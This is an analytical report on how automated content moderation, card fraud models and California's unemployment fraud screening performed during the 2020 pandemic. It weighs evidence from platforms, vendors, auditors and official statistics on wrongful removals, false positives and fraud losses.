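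Meta plans to have newer AI models do more of its content review over the next few years, and to keep people for the most sensitive and difficult decisions. It has also begun to use AI to help measure prevalence. In 2020 Facebook stopped measuring it partly because the people who labelled samples were needed elsewhere. Automated labelling could allow Meta to continue measuring during another staff shortage, but the figures would be less independent of the systems whose mistakes they are meant to reveal.

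## Wrongful removals and missed content: evidence from outside the platforms

People outside the companies could sometimes judge whether a removed post, or one left online, broke the rules, but they could rarely tell whether a reviewer would normally have seen it. Platforms made the same kinds of mistakes before March 2020, so an error from that year doesn't by itself show the effect of losing reviewers.

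### The spam filter of 17 March 2020

On the evening of 17 March, Facebook started blocking legitimate news articles about the coronavirus as spam. Gizmodo reported that Alex Stamos, the company's former chief security officer, suggested this could be the start of machine learning "going nuts with less human oversight". The timing made this plausible, since Facebook had announced the day before that it was sending reviewers home.

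Facebook's Guy Rosen blamed "a bug in an anti-spam system" for the removals and said it had nothing to do with the changes in staffing, according to Paul (2020), in *Facebook bug causes legitimate coronavirus posts to be marked as spam*, a Reuters report. In a longer copy of the report at An-Najah News, he explained that an automated system that removes links to abusive websites had wrongly removed many other posts too.

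Nobody outside Facebook could check this, but the pattern of errors fits Rosen's account better than Stamos's. The filter removed posts on all topics, and Facebook had restored them by the time Reuters published its story on 18 March. Most reviewers stayed away for months, so if their absence had caused the errors, the errors should have continued. A filter for bad links also presumably acts without waiting for human review, so sending reviewers home would not have removed a check on it. Having fewer staff might still have delayed the discovery of the fault, and Rosen's statement did not rule that out.

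### A breast cancer post on Instagram

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted an image on Instagram for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A model trained to detect nudity removed the post with no person involved, even though Facebook's rules expressly allowed nipples in posts about breast cancer. The user appealed to Facebook and then to the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to make binding rulings on disputed posts.

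Facebook restored the post in early December, after the Oversight Board took the case, and then argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board disagreed and overturned the removal in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, published in January 2021. It noted that the post had been offline for the rest of the campaign. The Board accepted that platforms need automation to find harmful content, and may need it to remove child abuse images immediately. But it held that removing adult nudity by automation alone, without safeguards, restricted expression too much and was likely to affect women most.

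The Board said the error occurred because the system had failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. Meta replied in *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* that its model did take text in images into account. It said it could not simply exempt posts with those words, because some people added them to pornography and other banned images to get past the filter. Meta thought the real difficulty was that the model had few examples to learn from, because breast cancer posts were rare among nude images.

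If Meta is right, the error shows a weakness in its rule for automating removals. Meta typically allowed automation only when the model was at least as accurate as reviewers. But if one in every thousand images a model judges is about breast cancer, the model could get all of those wrong and still be right 99.9% of the time. A reviewer who made slightly more mistakes overall might have recognized the campaign image immediately.

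The removal would probably have happened without the pandemic. Meta improved its detection of breast cancer posts in July 2021. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, in one 30-day period in early 2023 the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 items that the old system would have removed. The comparison implies that, without the change, Instagram would still have been removing such posts automatically three years after reviewers first went home, although some of those items will have broken the rules.

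The shortage of reviewers may explain why the appeal failed and the mistake lasted until December, but it does not explain the original removal. Meta told the Board that a person reviewed every appeal over nudity except when COVID-19 limited its capacity. The Board could not establish whether anyone had reviewed this one, and wrote only that the removal had "potentially" escaped human review.

Several of the Oversight Board's recommendations would have made such questions easier to answer. The outcomes below come from the Board's recommendation tracker and, for the first row, from an update by Meta (2023).

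| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Tell users when automation acted on their post | Meta said it completed worldwide notices in late 2022 |
| Let users appeal automated nudity removals to a person | Meta declined after studying feasibility |
| Audit a representative sample of automated removals | Meta reported doing this but published nothing to demonstrate it |
| Publish the number of automated removals under each rule, and the share reversed | Meta reported progress |

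The audit was the most useful of these for measuring errors because, like the samples Meta now uses to measure precision, it would include removals that nobody appealed. The sample could be small. If reviewers checked 1,000 randomly chosen automated removals and found 100 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 10%, plus or minus about 1.9 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000)). That margin would be almost the same whether the platform had removed one million posts or ten million. An audit of this size in April 2020, compared with one from February, would have shown how much the error rate rose. Meta did not respond to the recommendation separately. A later version of the Oversight Board's tracker records that the company made it part of its work on detecting text in images.

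### Syrian war footage on YouTube

Syrian Archive, a nonprofit that preserves footage from conflict zones, could count missing videos without YouTube's help. It looks for accounts that post human rights material and saves copies of their posts on its own servers. Each month it runs a script to check whether the originals are still online.

Jeff Deutch, a researcher for the group, said that the rate at which YouTube took down Syrian human rights videos had "roughly doubled" since the beginning of 2020, according to a Thomson Reuters Foundation story in the Taipei Times (2020). The rise in the figures he gave, from 13% to 20%, is an increase of about half. In May 2020 the group found that more than 350,000 videos had disappeared, compared with 200,000 in May 2019.

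These numbers fit YouTube's statement that it had chosen to accept more mistakes in removing violent extremism. Deutch said that automated systems often can't tell extremist videos from records of human rights abuses. But the comparison periods are too long to isolate the effect of losing reviewers. YouTube still had its reviewers for about ten of the twelve months between the two May counts, and for the first part of 2020. The script's basic check also shows only that a video is gone, and in some cases the uploader may have deleted it.

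The count can also jump when YouTube closes a few large channels. The New Arab reported that about 180 channels connected with Syria had closed after YouTube began using machine learning in 2017 to look for objectionable videos. Syrian Archive helped recover about 20 of them, with about 400,000 videos, an average of 20,000 per channel. Closing eight channels of that size could account for the entire increase between May 2019 and May 2020. YouTube had removed and restored Syrian footage on a large scale well before the pandemic, so a high count in 2020 was not new in itself.

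Another case in the same story is more clearly linked to the period. In June 2020 Baraa Razzouk, a student journalist in Idlib, started receiving automated emails from YouTube about videos he had made of protests and daily life. After the Thomson Reuters Foundation asked about his account, YouTube restored 17 videos and said it had deleted them by mistake. He had not appealed, so the videos might never have been among YouTube's reinstatements if a journalist had not asked. The company blamed the huge number of videos on its site and did not say whether a person had checked his before it removed them.

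An archive can also miss many removals, because it can't copy a video that disappears before anyone finds it. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* cites YouTube's figures for January to March 2020, when about half of the videos YouTube removed after automated flagging had no views before removal. If automated removal became faster after March, Syrian Archive would have missed a growing share of these removals. The group could not run the same check on Facebook, because the company restricted outside researchers' access to its data.

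Human Rights Watch made a similar check of the posts and videos cited in its own reports and found that 619 of 5,396, or 11%, were no longer available. It had cited some of them as early as 2007 and did not record when each one disappeared, so the count shows that investigators were losing evidence but not whether they lost it faster in 2020.

### Hateful posts that stayed up

Missed content is harder to count from outside a platform, because outsiders don't know everything it should have removed. They can instead report plainly illegal posts and count how many the platform takes down. Three French groups, the Jewish students' union UEJF and the anti-discrimination groups SOS Racisme and SOS Homophobie, did this during France's first lockdown.

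For *La Haine en ligne se propage pendant le confinement* (2020), UEJF, SOS Racisme and SOS Homophobie searched Twitter for a list of racist, antisemitic and homophobic phrases. With lawyers' help, they discarded tweets that were not clearly illegal, then reported 1,110 of the rest and checked each one three to five days later. Twitter had removed 126 of them, or 11.4%. On Facebook, they found 78 posts by hand, and Facebook removed 53, or 68%. They could not test YouTube because it hid a reported comment from the person who reported it, even when everyone else could still see it.

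The Twitter figures are slightly inconsistent. The totals for the three kinds of hatred add up to 1,222 reports and 127 removals, which would make the removal rate 10.4%. Either way, Twitter left about nine in ten of the reported tweets online for at least several days.

This shows serious under-enforcement during lockdown, but not that enforcement had become worse, because the groups compared the number of hateful tweets before and after 17 March, not the share that Twitter removed. The only earlier test for comparison dates from 2016, when Fortune (2016) reported that the same groups were preparing legal complaints against the platforms. Twitter deleted 4% of the posts they flagged, YouTube 7% and Facebook 34%, according to Business Insider's *Facebook, Twitter, and YouTube are being sued in France*.

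Both Twitter and Facebook did better in the 2020 test than in the 2016 one. Losing reviewers may still have done harm, because the improvement could have come from four years of new technology, public pressure and rule changes, or from the groups choosing different kinds of posts. Staffing alone is also a poor guide to performance, since Facebook had just sent its contract reviewers home yet removed a far larger share of the reported posts than Twitter did.

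A rise in hateful posts could have reduced the share removed even if every reviewer had stayed at work. The groups counted 3,278 matching tweets from 5 February to 16 March and 4,715 from 17 March to 27 April, about 44% more. If reports rose by as much and review capacity stayed the same, the share of reports that reviewers could check would fall to about 70% of its earlier level. A loss of reviewers would lower it further, but the test can't separate the two causes.

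### What Facebook's moderators said

In November 2020 more than 200 Facebook content moderators, most of them working through outside firms, protested against being ordered back to offices. In *Open letter from content moderators re* (2020), which the legal campaign group Foxglove helped organize, they said Facebook had tried and failed to replace them with AI. They wrote that "important speech got swept into the maw of the Facebook filter" while risky content, such as self-harm, stayed up.

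The signatories had direct knowledge of the work, and their claim about self-harm agrees with the fall in Facebook's own count of actions on such content that spring. But they gave no numbers, and they cited a Politico article rather than their own records for the claim that AI had failed. They were also arguing for hazard pay, direct employment and the right to work from home, and their case was stronger if Facebook could not manage without them.

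The letter's most specific testimony was that managers had told moderators they would no longer see some kinds of content, such as graphic violence and child abuse, in their review tool. The signatories took this to mean that machines were now making those decisions. That is possible, but Facebook had also announced in March that it would give child exploitation cases to its own employees and send contractors less upsetting material. A contractor's queue would look the same in either case. The signatories also complained that moderators working on child abuse had been given higher targets during the pandemic, so people were still reviewing at least some of that content.

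In Michigan Public's *'Without Our Work, Facebook Is Unusable'* (2020), a Facebook spokesman said that most reviewers were still working from home, that the company valued their work, and that its offices exceeded health guidance. The quoted reply did not address the claims about AI. CPL, one of the outside firms, said its staff could not do the work from home. As with YouTube, the decision to bring people back doesn't show how often the automated systems had been wrong.

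### The data that researchers asked for

On 22 April 2020, organizations and academics including the Association for Progressive Communications (2020) wrote to the platforms asking them to preserve the content they removed during the pandemic. They also asked the companies to record which removals no person had reviewed, whether users had tried to appeal, and which user reports had gone unanswered. The letter requested transparency reports on COVID-19 removals and later access for researchers and journalists, with safeguards for privacy. It had 75 signatories, according to BIRN's *Tech Giants Urged to Preserve Blocked Content About Virus*. One of them, the Committee to Protect Journalists (2020), warned that without the data it would be virtually impossible to understand how automated moderation was affecting news.

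In May 2020, Human Rights Watch asked Facebook, Twitter and Google about removed content. Facebook replied in August that the law limited how long it could hold such content before deleting it, and that law enforcement could ask it to keep material for longer. Twitter said it kept different types of information for different lengths of time. Google had not answered when the group published its findings. Human Rights Watch knew of no case in which a company had given independent groups or journalists access to removed content that it had not restored.

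The Oversight Board later asked Facebook for statistics on much of the same information. After a case about a claimed COVID-19 cure, it recommended a report on enforcement during the pandemic, including the share of removals that relied entirely on automation and the number of cases in which Facebook had withdrawn appeals altogether. In its November 2021 update, Meta (2021) reclassified this request as work it already did. According to the Oversight Board's tracker, Meta published nothing to demonstrate this.

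Little research has used the sudden loss of reviewers as a natural experiment, though it looks like an ideal one, and the missing records help explain why. Researchers have studied moderation during the pandemic. For example, *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), which presents a dataset of moderation actions, cites a paper called *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*. But evidence that a platform moderated badly in 2020 does not establish that missing reviewers were the reason.

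A before-and-after comparison can't show how much losing reviewers affected errors, because lockdowns changed what people posted in the same weeks. A researcher could compare content that depended heavily on reviewers with content that machines already handled. If errors rose by eight percentage points in the first and three in the second, the extra five points would be the estimated effect of losing reviewers. This works only if errors in both would otherwise have risen equally, which is doubtful for subjects as different as self-harm and spam. It would be safer to compare offices that reopened at different times and check whether errors fell first in the content handled by the offices that reopened first.

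In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), one of whom worked at Meta, used the company's scores to study 412 million Facebook comments. They compared comments just above a cutoff with comments just below it, a regression discontinuity design that assumes the two groups are otherwise alike. Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads of 20 or fewer comments, while hiding one had no clear effect. The study examined how people behave after a removal and did not estimate how many removals were wrong.

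The same kind of data could measure the wrongful removals of spring 2020 more directly. If a platform lowered its cutoff for automatic removal that March, posts with scores between the old cutoff and the new one would normally have gone to a reviewer. Having people judge a random sample of these posts would show how many the platform removed by mistake because no reviewer was available. Outside researchers could not do this because they had neither the scores nor the removed posts.

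## Card and benefit fraud screening: accounts from vendors, card networks and auditors

Most public information about how card fraud models performed in 2020 comes from companies that sell or use them. Card companies don't usually report how many legitimate payments they refuse, whereas content platforms published counts of removals and appeals. Official statistics count successful fraud, so they are useful for checking some of the companies' claims. The clearest evidence on false positives comes from California, which screened its unemployment claims for fraud at the end of 2020. The state legislature's advisers later reported how many of the flagged claims were genuine.

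### How a move to online shopping raises false positives

After a covariate shift, a fixed cutoff can flag many more legitimate payments even if people commit no more fraud and each kind of payment scores as it did before. In a hypothetical example, customers make a million legitimate payments, and the cutoff flags 0.1% of those made in shops and 1% of those made online. The number of false positives then rises as more of the payments move online.

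The last two rows of the table apply the same invented rates to the real mix of US debit card payments in 2019 and 2020, taken from the Federal Reserve's *2021 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*. Card-not-present payments rose from 23.3% of the total in 2019 to 30.5% in 2020.

| Mix of legitimate payments | Flagged in shops | Flagged online | All false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in shops, 20% online | 800 | 2,000 | 2,800 |
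| 50% in shops, 50% online | 500 | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| US debit mix, 2019 | 767 | 2,330 | 3,097 |
| US debit mix, 2020 | 695 | 3,050 | 3,745 |

False positives nearly double under the invented shift but rise by only 21% under the real one. The Federal Reserve's figure is an average for all of 2020, including the weeks before lockdown, so the increase was probably larger in April.

The example also assumes that new online shoppers get the same scores as experienced ones. A model that compares each purchase with the cardholder's history might flag new online shoppers more often. If 2% of the 300,000 payments that moved online scored above the cutoff, the total would be 8,500 instead of 5,500. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) suggests that such errors may have fallen more heavily on low-income and nonwhite Americans, who had been more likely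 to pay cash in shops. That is plausible, but the article has no data on whose payments card companies flagged.

### FICO's advice to raise the cutoff

Besides its credit scores, FICO sells software that scores card payments for fraud. About 9,000 financial institutions use it to screen 2 billion cards. Scores run from 1 to 999, and a higher score means fraud is more likely.

Dave (2022), in the Reuters story *When the AI goes haywire, bring on the humans*, reported FICO's account of its fraud model in the first months of the pandemic. Online purchases had historically been fraudulent more often than purchases in shops, and FICO had built the model on data in which most shopping took place in person. When customers moved online, the model's fraud scores rose, and automatic alarms alerted the team of 20 analysts who monitor the system. Scott Zoldi, FICO's chief analytics officer, said habits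 were changing too fast to rewrite the model. FICO instead advised US clients to raise the score above which they reviewed and rejected payments from 850 to 900. It said customers ultimately faced few refusals.

Zoldi said the change spared clients from reviewing 67% of the legitimate payments above the old cutoff. He also said that in the first six months of the pandemic, clients detected 25% more of total US fraud than would have been expected, and 60% more in the United Kingdom.

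A 67% cut would reduce the 5,500 false positives in the invented example to about 1,800, well below the original 2,800. False positives would have had to triple for a cut of that size to return them to their original level. Either the pandemic affected scores much more than the example assumes, or FICO's clients ended up reviewing fewer honest payments than they had before the pandemic.

Raising a cutoff also means giving up the fraud that scores just below the new one. Suppose that, alongside the 5,500 honest payments, 1,000 frauds score above 850, and that 200 of them fall between 850 and 900. The bank's choice then looks like this:

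| Cutoff | Honest payments flagged | Frauds flagged | Honest payments flagged per fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 5,500 | 1,000 | 5.5 |
| 900 | 1,815 | 800 | 2.3 |
| Difference (scores from 850 to 900) | 3,685 | 200 | 18.4 |

Raising the threshold from 850 to 900 stops the bank from flagging 3,685 honest payments but lets an assumed 200 frauds through. This is worthwhile only if missing a fraud is less than about 18 times as harmful as flagging an honest payment. FICO reported the reduction in flagged honest payments but not the number of frauds scoring between 850 and 900, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual ratio.

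If the scores stay the same and a bank can act on every flagged payment, raising the cutoff can't increase the amount of fraud it catches. Zoldi's detection figures therefore need another explanation, which may be a shortage of reviewers. If the bank in the example could review only 3,000 flagged payments and took them in order of arrival, a cutoff of 850 would flag 6,500 payments, and the bank would review fewer than half of them and find about 460 frauds. With the cutoff at 900, it could review all 2,615 flagged payments and find 800 frauds. A bank whose staff already reviewed the highest scores first would gain nothing from the higher cutoff, because they would find those 800 frauds either way.

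Another possibility is that criminals attempted more fraud. If attempts rose by 25% and banks caught the same share as before, they would detect 25% more fraud even if the model had not improved. "More of total" fraud may instead mean that banks caught a larger share, such as 50% where FICO had expected 40%. Telling these possibilities apart would require knowing what FICO expected, how it arrived at that expectation and how much fraud its clients missed. The UK figure is especially hard to attribute to the new cutoff because Dave mentions the advice only in connection with US clients.

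FICO had an interest in this story, which credits its monitoring team with averting a crisis, and Zoldi told it more than two years later. The change of cutoff is still believable, because it is a simple measure and the account includes the mildly embarrassing admission that the model would otherwise have led banks to refuse millions of honest purchases.

FICO told clients in its *COVID-19 Checklist for Banks* that airlines, hotels and entertainment no longer carried the same risk in online payments, a case of concept drift. A single new cutoff could not have fully corrected for this, because moving the cutoff changes how many payments a bank flags but not how the model ranks them. An outdated model could still rank an airline ticket above a riskier purchase.

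### Other firms' accounts

American Express issues its own cards and builds its own fraud models. According to Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021), supermarkets suddenly had many new customers, and people who used to shop in person were buying everything from pajamas to prescriptions online. These changes triggered new fraud alerts, so staff manually overrode the existing model for certain transactions it would probably have treated as suspicious.

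The company had been about to replace that model with one that used more than 1,000 decision trees to estimate the probability of fraud. The team expected to finish introducing the new model in March 2020 but instead reworked it, partly to analyse cardholders' responses to fraud alerts faster. Testing, which usually takes weeks, lasted from about March to September because the team could not get enough computing capacity from Amazon's cloud service as people around the world moved online. The new model went live for 10% of cardholders in November and for all 112 million cards in January 2021.

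The delay is strong evidence that the pandemic disrupted fraud model development, but weaker evidence about errors. Tech Brew doesn't report how many payments were refused before or after the overrides, and the unrevised version of the new model was never used on customers.

Featurespace, which sells fraud detection to financial and insurance companies, also had to revise its behaviour models to treat surges in demand for power tools and gardening supplies as normal, where they used to trigger alerts. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training* reports this in its summary of a May 2020 MIT Technology Review article, *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models* (Heaven, 2020). The revision does not prove that the models had failed badly, since a vendor might revise its models after a few hundred extra alerts or a few million.

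Chartis Research's *Fraud-busting in the new 'normal'* made the much broader claim that fraud systems were producing "dramatically more false positives". It added that many financial firms, with fewer staff available, were investigating fewer alerts and taking longer over each. If so, banks had lost review capacity, as the platforms had, while also dealing with more false positives. The trade publication Risk.net likewise reported, in *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems*, that detection systems based on past behaviour were "struggling to cope".

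The Chartis and Risk.net reports are not independent confirmation of each other, because both organisations belong to the publisher Infopro Digital and the reports share some wording. Chartis, which analyses the market for risk technology, recommended that firms buy more of that technology. It gave no figures for false positives.

*Cybercriminals adapt to coronavirus faster than the A.I. cops hunting them* (Kahn, 2020) reported a warning from Michal Pechoucek, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company Avast, that firms with too many false alarms would switch off their systems or raise the thresholds, which could let more fraud through. FICO was advising its US clients to raise thresholds at around that time. Pechoucek also thought that attackers might deliberately set off false alarms so that analysts would learn to ignore them. Avast sold security software, and Pechoucek had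 invested in Resistant AI, a start-up that protects banks' automated systems, so he too had something to gain from concern about these risks.

Ajay Bhalla, who ran Mastercard's cyber and intelligence business, was more confident. He told Kahn that people had moved online but had not much changed what they bought, which brands they chose or how much they spent. He said this meant that a system that also checked the delivery address, device and internet address could cope easily. He allowed for exceptions, such as a manager working from home who uses a personal laptop and a company card to send something to a colleague's house. Mastercard sells fraud protection to the banks on its network, and Bhalla gave no error rates.

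His description doesn't fit the run on gardening supplies or American Express's account, in which staff saw large purchases and customers in unfamiliar stores. Both companies could still be right about their own systems. A network that recognizes the customer's device and address has evidence that doesn't depend on what the customer buys, whereas a model that relies heavily on shop type or purchase size loses some of its best information when habits change.

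Feedzai, which sells fraud detection to banks including Citigroup and Lloyds, made the strongest claim of resilience. In a Feedzai blog post written almost three months into the crisis, its vice president Jaime Ferreira said the company had not needed to adjust its models or change any thresholds. He gave several reasons:

- The models compared each card with its own past spending, and the company kept the profiles up to date with new payments.
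- The training data included peaks such as Black Friday, so a burst of buying was not new.
- Some customers had always made large grocery purchases, so the models had already learned that these were usually honest.
- Most payments are honest, so an unfamiliar kind of payment tends to get a low score.

Unusual activity does not always raise a fraud score. A model trained mainly on honest payments may instead miss fraud when patterns are unfamiliar. But comparing people with their own past gives little protection when their habits change. Ferreira's example of suspicious behaviour was a man who normally spends $500 a week and suddenly spends $1,000, in several quick payments, at a merchant known for fraud and at an hour when he is usually asleep. Someone stockpiling in March 2020 could easily have doubled their spending and made several payments in quick succession.

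Ferreira's evidence is also hard to interpret. He wrote that the number of payments fell steeply while alert rates stayed flat and the number of alerts was very stable. All three can be true only if "alert rate" means something other than alerts per payment, such as alerts per day. If a bank's payments fall from 1 million to 700,000 and it still gets 5,000 alerts, the rate per payment rises from 0.5% to 0.71%.

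Pedro Bizarro, Feedzai's chief science officer, had given Kahn a different explanation in April. He said models should be retrained on new data, and that five days of payments at a large national bank could be enough. Five days would supply tens of millions of payments, but many victims don't notice a fraud that quickly, so some frauds in the sample would still be labeled "honest". Being able to retrain models easily is also different from never having to adjust them, though the two Feedzai accounts may describe different clients.

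Bizarro also said that criminals had often used stolen cards to buy expensive goods, including airline tickets, many of which were no longer available. Feedzai was now seeing "sugar and rice" fraud, in which criminals bought groceries and other everyday items that were less likely to stand out. A bank that stopped flagging large grocery orders to spare honest customers would therefore also have weakened its checks on this kind of fraud.

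### Checking the claims against official figures

Fraud losses equal the value of attempted fraud multiplied by the share that banks fail to stop, so a fall in losses could mean better detection or fewer attempts. None of the official series includes legitimate payments that banks refused, so they can't show whether false positives rose.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK card fraud losses | about £620 million | £574.2 million | £524.5 million |
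| European card fraud, share of spending | 0.036% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| US debit card fraud, share of spending | 0.124% | not surveyed | 0.175% |

The UK figures come from UK Finance, the banking trade body, whose annual report, *Fraud the Facts 2021* (2021), is the standard source for the industry's losses. *Payment card fraud major cause of losses in 2020*, a summary of the report's findings, says that losses fell 7% that year but cases rose 3%, to more than 2.8 million. The 2019 amount in the table is calculated from that 7% fall. UK Finance reported that losses fell a further 7% in 2021, while the number of cases was unchanged.

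The average loss per case fell by about 10% in 2020, to £203. UK Finance attributed this to card issuers spotting fraud sooner, which would support the vendors' account. But "sugar and rice" fraud, in which criminals use stolen cards to buy groceries, would also have lowered the average, because groceries cost less than purchases such as flights.

FICO's UK claim seems bold compared with a figure from Take Five, the industry's anti-fraud campaign, which says banks stopped £6.73 of every £10 of attempted unauthorized fraud in 2020. If that was 60% more than expected, the expected amount was only about £4.20, and at that rate losses on the same attempts would have been 77% higher. FICO's expectation must therefore have been very pessimistic, if its clients were typical and "more" meant a larger share. The comparison is rough, since the Take Five figure includes online banking fraud and covers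 banks that did not use FICO.

In Europe, card fraud fell about as much as card spending in 2020, by 7.7% compared with 6.9%. These figures are from the European Central Bank's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021* and cover cards issued in the Single Euro Payments Area, which is somewhat larger than the euro area. The 2019 share in the table is calculated from the totals in a press release by the European Central Bank (2023), €1.87 billion of fraud on €5.16 trillion of payments.

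Most of the 2020 fall was in fraud at shops and cash machines, which dropped by 27.7%. The European Central Bank's figures imply that card-not-present fraud fell by only about 3%. Even that is reassuring for a year when so many people started shopping online, and it gives no sign that fraud models let through a wave of fraud. Closed borders also helped, because payments outside the card's home country account for most card fraud. The bank attributes much of the larger decline in 2021 to strong customer authentication, an EU requirement for extra proof of identity in online payments, which payment companies had to apply by the end of 2020. Fraud models probably had little to do with that decline.

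In the United States, by contrast, fraud losses among the larger debit card issuers that the Federal Reserve surveys rose from 12.4 to 17.5 cents per $100 between 2019 and 2021. Fraudulent payments also rose, from 77 to 108 in every 100,000. Losses had been climbing since 2011, but only by about 0.6 cents a year.

Online shopping explains little of the rise in debit fraud losses. In 2021 card-not-present payments made up about 45% of debit spending and half of fraud losses, so their losses per dollar were only about a fifth higher than those of other payments. At those rates, moving ten percentage points of spending online would raise losses by roughly 0.3 cents per $100, compared with an actual rise of 5.1 cents. Even if the difference in risk were three times as large, the shift would account for only about a fifth of the increase. Either criminals made more attempts or banks stopped a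 smaller share of them.

Zoldi's claim that US detection improved could still be true. His figure was for six months of 2020, a year in which the Federal Reserve did not survey fraud, and its survey leaves out credit cards. But the increase in losses was not a passing effect of lockdown, since they were still 17.6 cents per $100 in 2023, according to RegAlert's summary of the Federal Reserve's later report.

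Feedzai described its models as unaffected and later headlined a report with a 60% rise in the fraud rate. That is well above the 41% two-year increase in US debit losses per dollar, and the European figures show no comparable rise. Feedzai's clients may have had a worse year than most, but a vendor's fraud count can also rise because the vendor flags more transactions.

Criminals also moved to frauds that card models don't screen. UK Finance reported that card fraud fell in 2020 while online banking fraud and authorized push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money themselves, increased. In the United States, some of the worst losses were on prepaid cards, where fraud reached $2.22 per $100 in 2021 and the average fraudulent payment tripled from $39 to $117. States were using prepaid cards to pay unemployment benefits, which had become a major target for fraud.

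### California's frozen unemployment claims

Congress created a temporary unemployment benefit for self-employed workers in 2020 and required less proof of identity and earnings than the regular program did, so that money would go out fast. Large-scale fraud followed. California's Employment Development Department estimated in January 2021 that at least 10%, and perhaps 27%, of all unemployment benefits it had paid during the pandemic were fraudulent.

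In December 2020 the California Employment Development Department had a contractor screen nearly 10 million claims for signs of fraud. KPBS (2022) reported that the software belonged to a subsidiary of Thomson Reuters, and a later department document identifies the company's fraud tools as Pondera and CLEAR. The department stopped payment on 1.4 million accounts on 26 December, according to Cal OES's *Local, State and Federal Law Enforcement Collaborate to Protect Californians*.

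Later reports often give 1.1 million instead of 1.4 million. The Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* explains that the department suspended 1.4 million claims and sent 1.1 million of them to an identity check. CBS News' *1.4 Million Virus Unemployment Claims Suspended In California* gives a larger number, 3.5 million, for all the claims that the department considered potentially fraudulent, including nearly 2 million that it had already disqualified.

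The California Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, found in *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) that 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims, or 55%, were legitimate. To get their money back, claimants had to prove their identity through ID.me, a private online verification service. They received nothing during the several weeks this took.

The office had criticized the freeze from the start. In its January 2021 presentation, *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD*, the office said it was unclear what information the state had used to select the claims. The department had stopped people's payments first and begun notifying them only on 6 January.

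At most 45% of the flagged claims were fraudulent, and the true share was probably lower. By mid-February 2021, about 409,000 people had verified their identity, while the department knew or suspected fraud in only 67,000 cases. Another 454,000 people had never opened the email asking them to verify, and 71,000 had given up or could not complete the check. The number verified later reached 600,000, so roughly 190,000 people who had not passed by February turned out to be genuine.

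Claimants' failure to reply was poor evidence of fraud, but the department relied on it when it estimated fraud in the regular state program. The Legislative Analyst's Office pointed out that many people had already used up their benefits and had no reason to reply, and that others may have given up after failing to submit documents. It thought fraud in the regular program might be as low as $100 million, compared with the department's estimate of $1.3 billion.

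Between 6% and 45% of the flagged claims were therefore fraudulent, with the low figure assuming that only the 67,000 known or suspected cases were fraud. The department estimated that 10% to 27% of benefits were fraudulent, so the software would be no better than choosing claims at random if the low figure were right, but a useful screen if the high one were. The comparison is loose because one estimate counts claims and the other counts money. A few of the 600,000 may also have been ineligible for other reasons, since an ID.me check confirms who someone is, not whether they qualified for benefits.

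This evidence is better than anything available for cards because the state asked everyone in the group to prove their identity, whereas appeals against YouTube's removals came only from people who chose to complain. It still doesn't show how much fraud there was among the nearly 9 million claims the software did not flag.

California is also not a case of an old model failing because behaviour changed, since the benefit was new and there were no earlier claims to show what normal ones looked like. The harm came mainly from how the department acted on the flags. According to a timeline by the California Senate Republican Caucus (2024), a partisan source, the department suspended the claims without reviewing them. The Legislative Analyst also reports that the department stopped payments before checking identities.

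Staff could hardly have reviewed a million claims by hand. In September 2020 a team appointed by the governor had found that the department was already sending more claims to manual processing than it could handle. But the department could have asked claimants to prove their identity before it stopped their payments. In an August 2022 report, the California Legislative Analyst's Office proposed giving people 30 days to do so, and it repeated its criticism of the missing notice in a presentation that September. The 30 days would have spared most of the 600,000 an interruption, but anyone using a stolen identity would have received another month's benefits.

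## Why US credit scores rose while unemployment did

In April 2020 US unemployment reached 14.8%, well above its peak in the 2008 financial crisis, yet credit scores went up. *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, 2021), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study, found that the average household score rose from 712.5 in March to 719.0 in September, after staying close to 712 for a year and a half. Low scores rose most. The 5th percentile went from 535 to 551, while the 95th gained half a point. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, scores took three years to make the same relative gain.

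During the pandemic, lenders had to report many paused loans as up to date, so missed payments on those loans did not appear in credit records. Households also owed less on their credit cards, because the government sent them money and they had fewer ways to spend it during lockdowns. Economists within the Federal Reserve System disagreed in 2021 about which change did more to raise scores.

### What goes into a score

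Kowalik and colleagues used the Equifax Risk Score, which predicts whether a borrower will fall 90 or more days behind on a payment within 24 months. Equifax keeps the formula secret, but FICO publishes approximate weights for its own score. FinRegLab's *Disaster-Related Credit Reporting Options* (2020) lists them as 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of loans. One account more than 30 days late can lower a score by 40 to 100 points.

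Credit scores do not use employment or income, so losing a job lowers a score only if the borrower then misses a payment, builds up larger card balances or applies for more credit.

One measure of amounts owed is utilization, the share of a card's limit that the borrower is using. Someone who owes $4,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit has a utilization of 80%, and paying off $500 lowers it to 70%. Unlike a missed payment, which stays on file for years, utilization can change from one month to the next.

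### The CARES Act reporting rule

The reporting rule, now part of the U.S. Code, applies when a lender grants an "accommodation" to a consumer affected by the pandemic. This can be a deferred or partial payment, forbearance, a change to the contract or any other relief. If the borrower makes whatever payments the agreement still requires, the lender must report the account as follows:

- An account that was current before the relief stays current.
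- An account that was already delinquent keeps its delinquent status while the relief lasts. If the borrower brings it up to date in that time, the lender must report it as current.
- The rule does not cover accounts that the lender has charged off, or written off as a loss.

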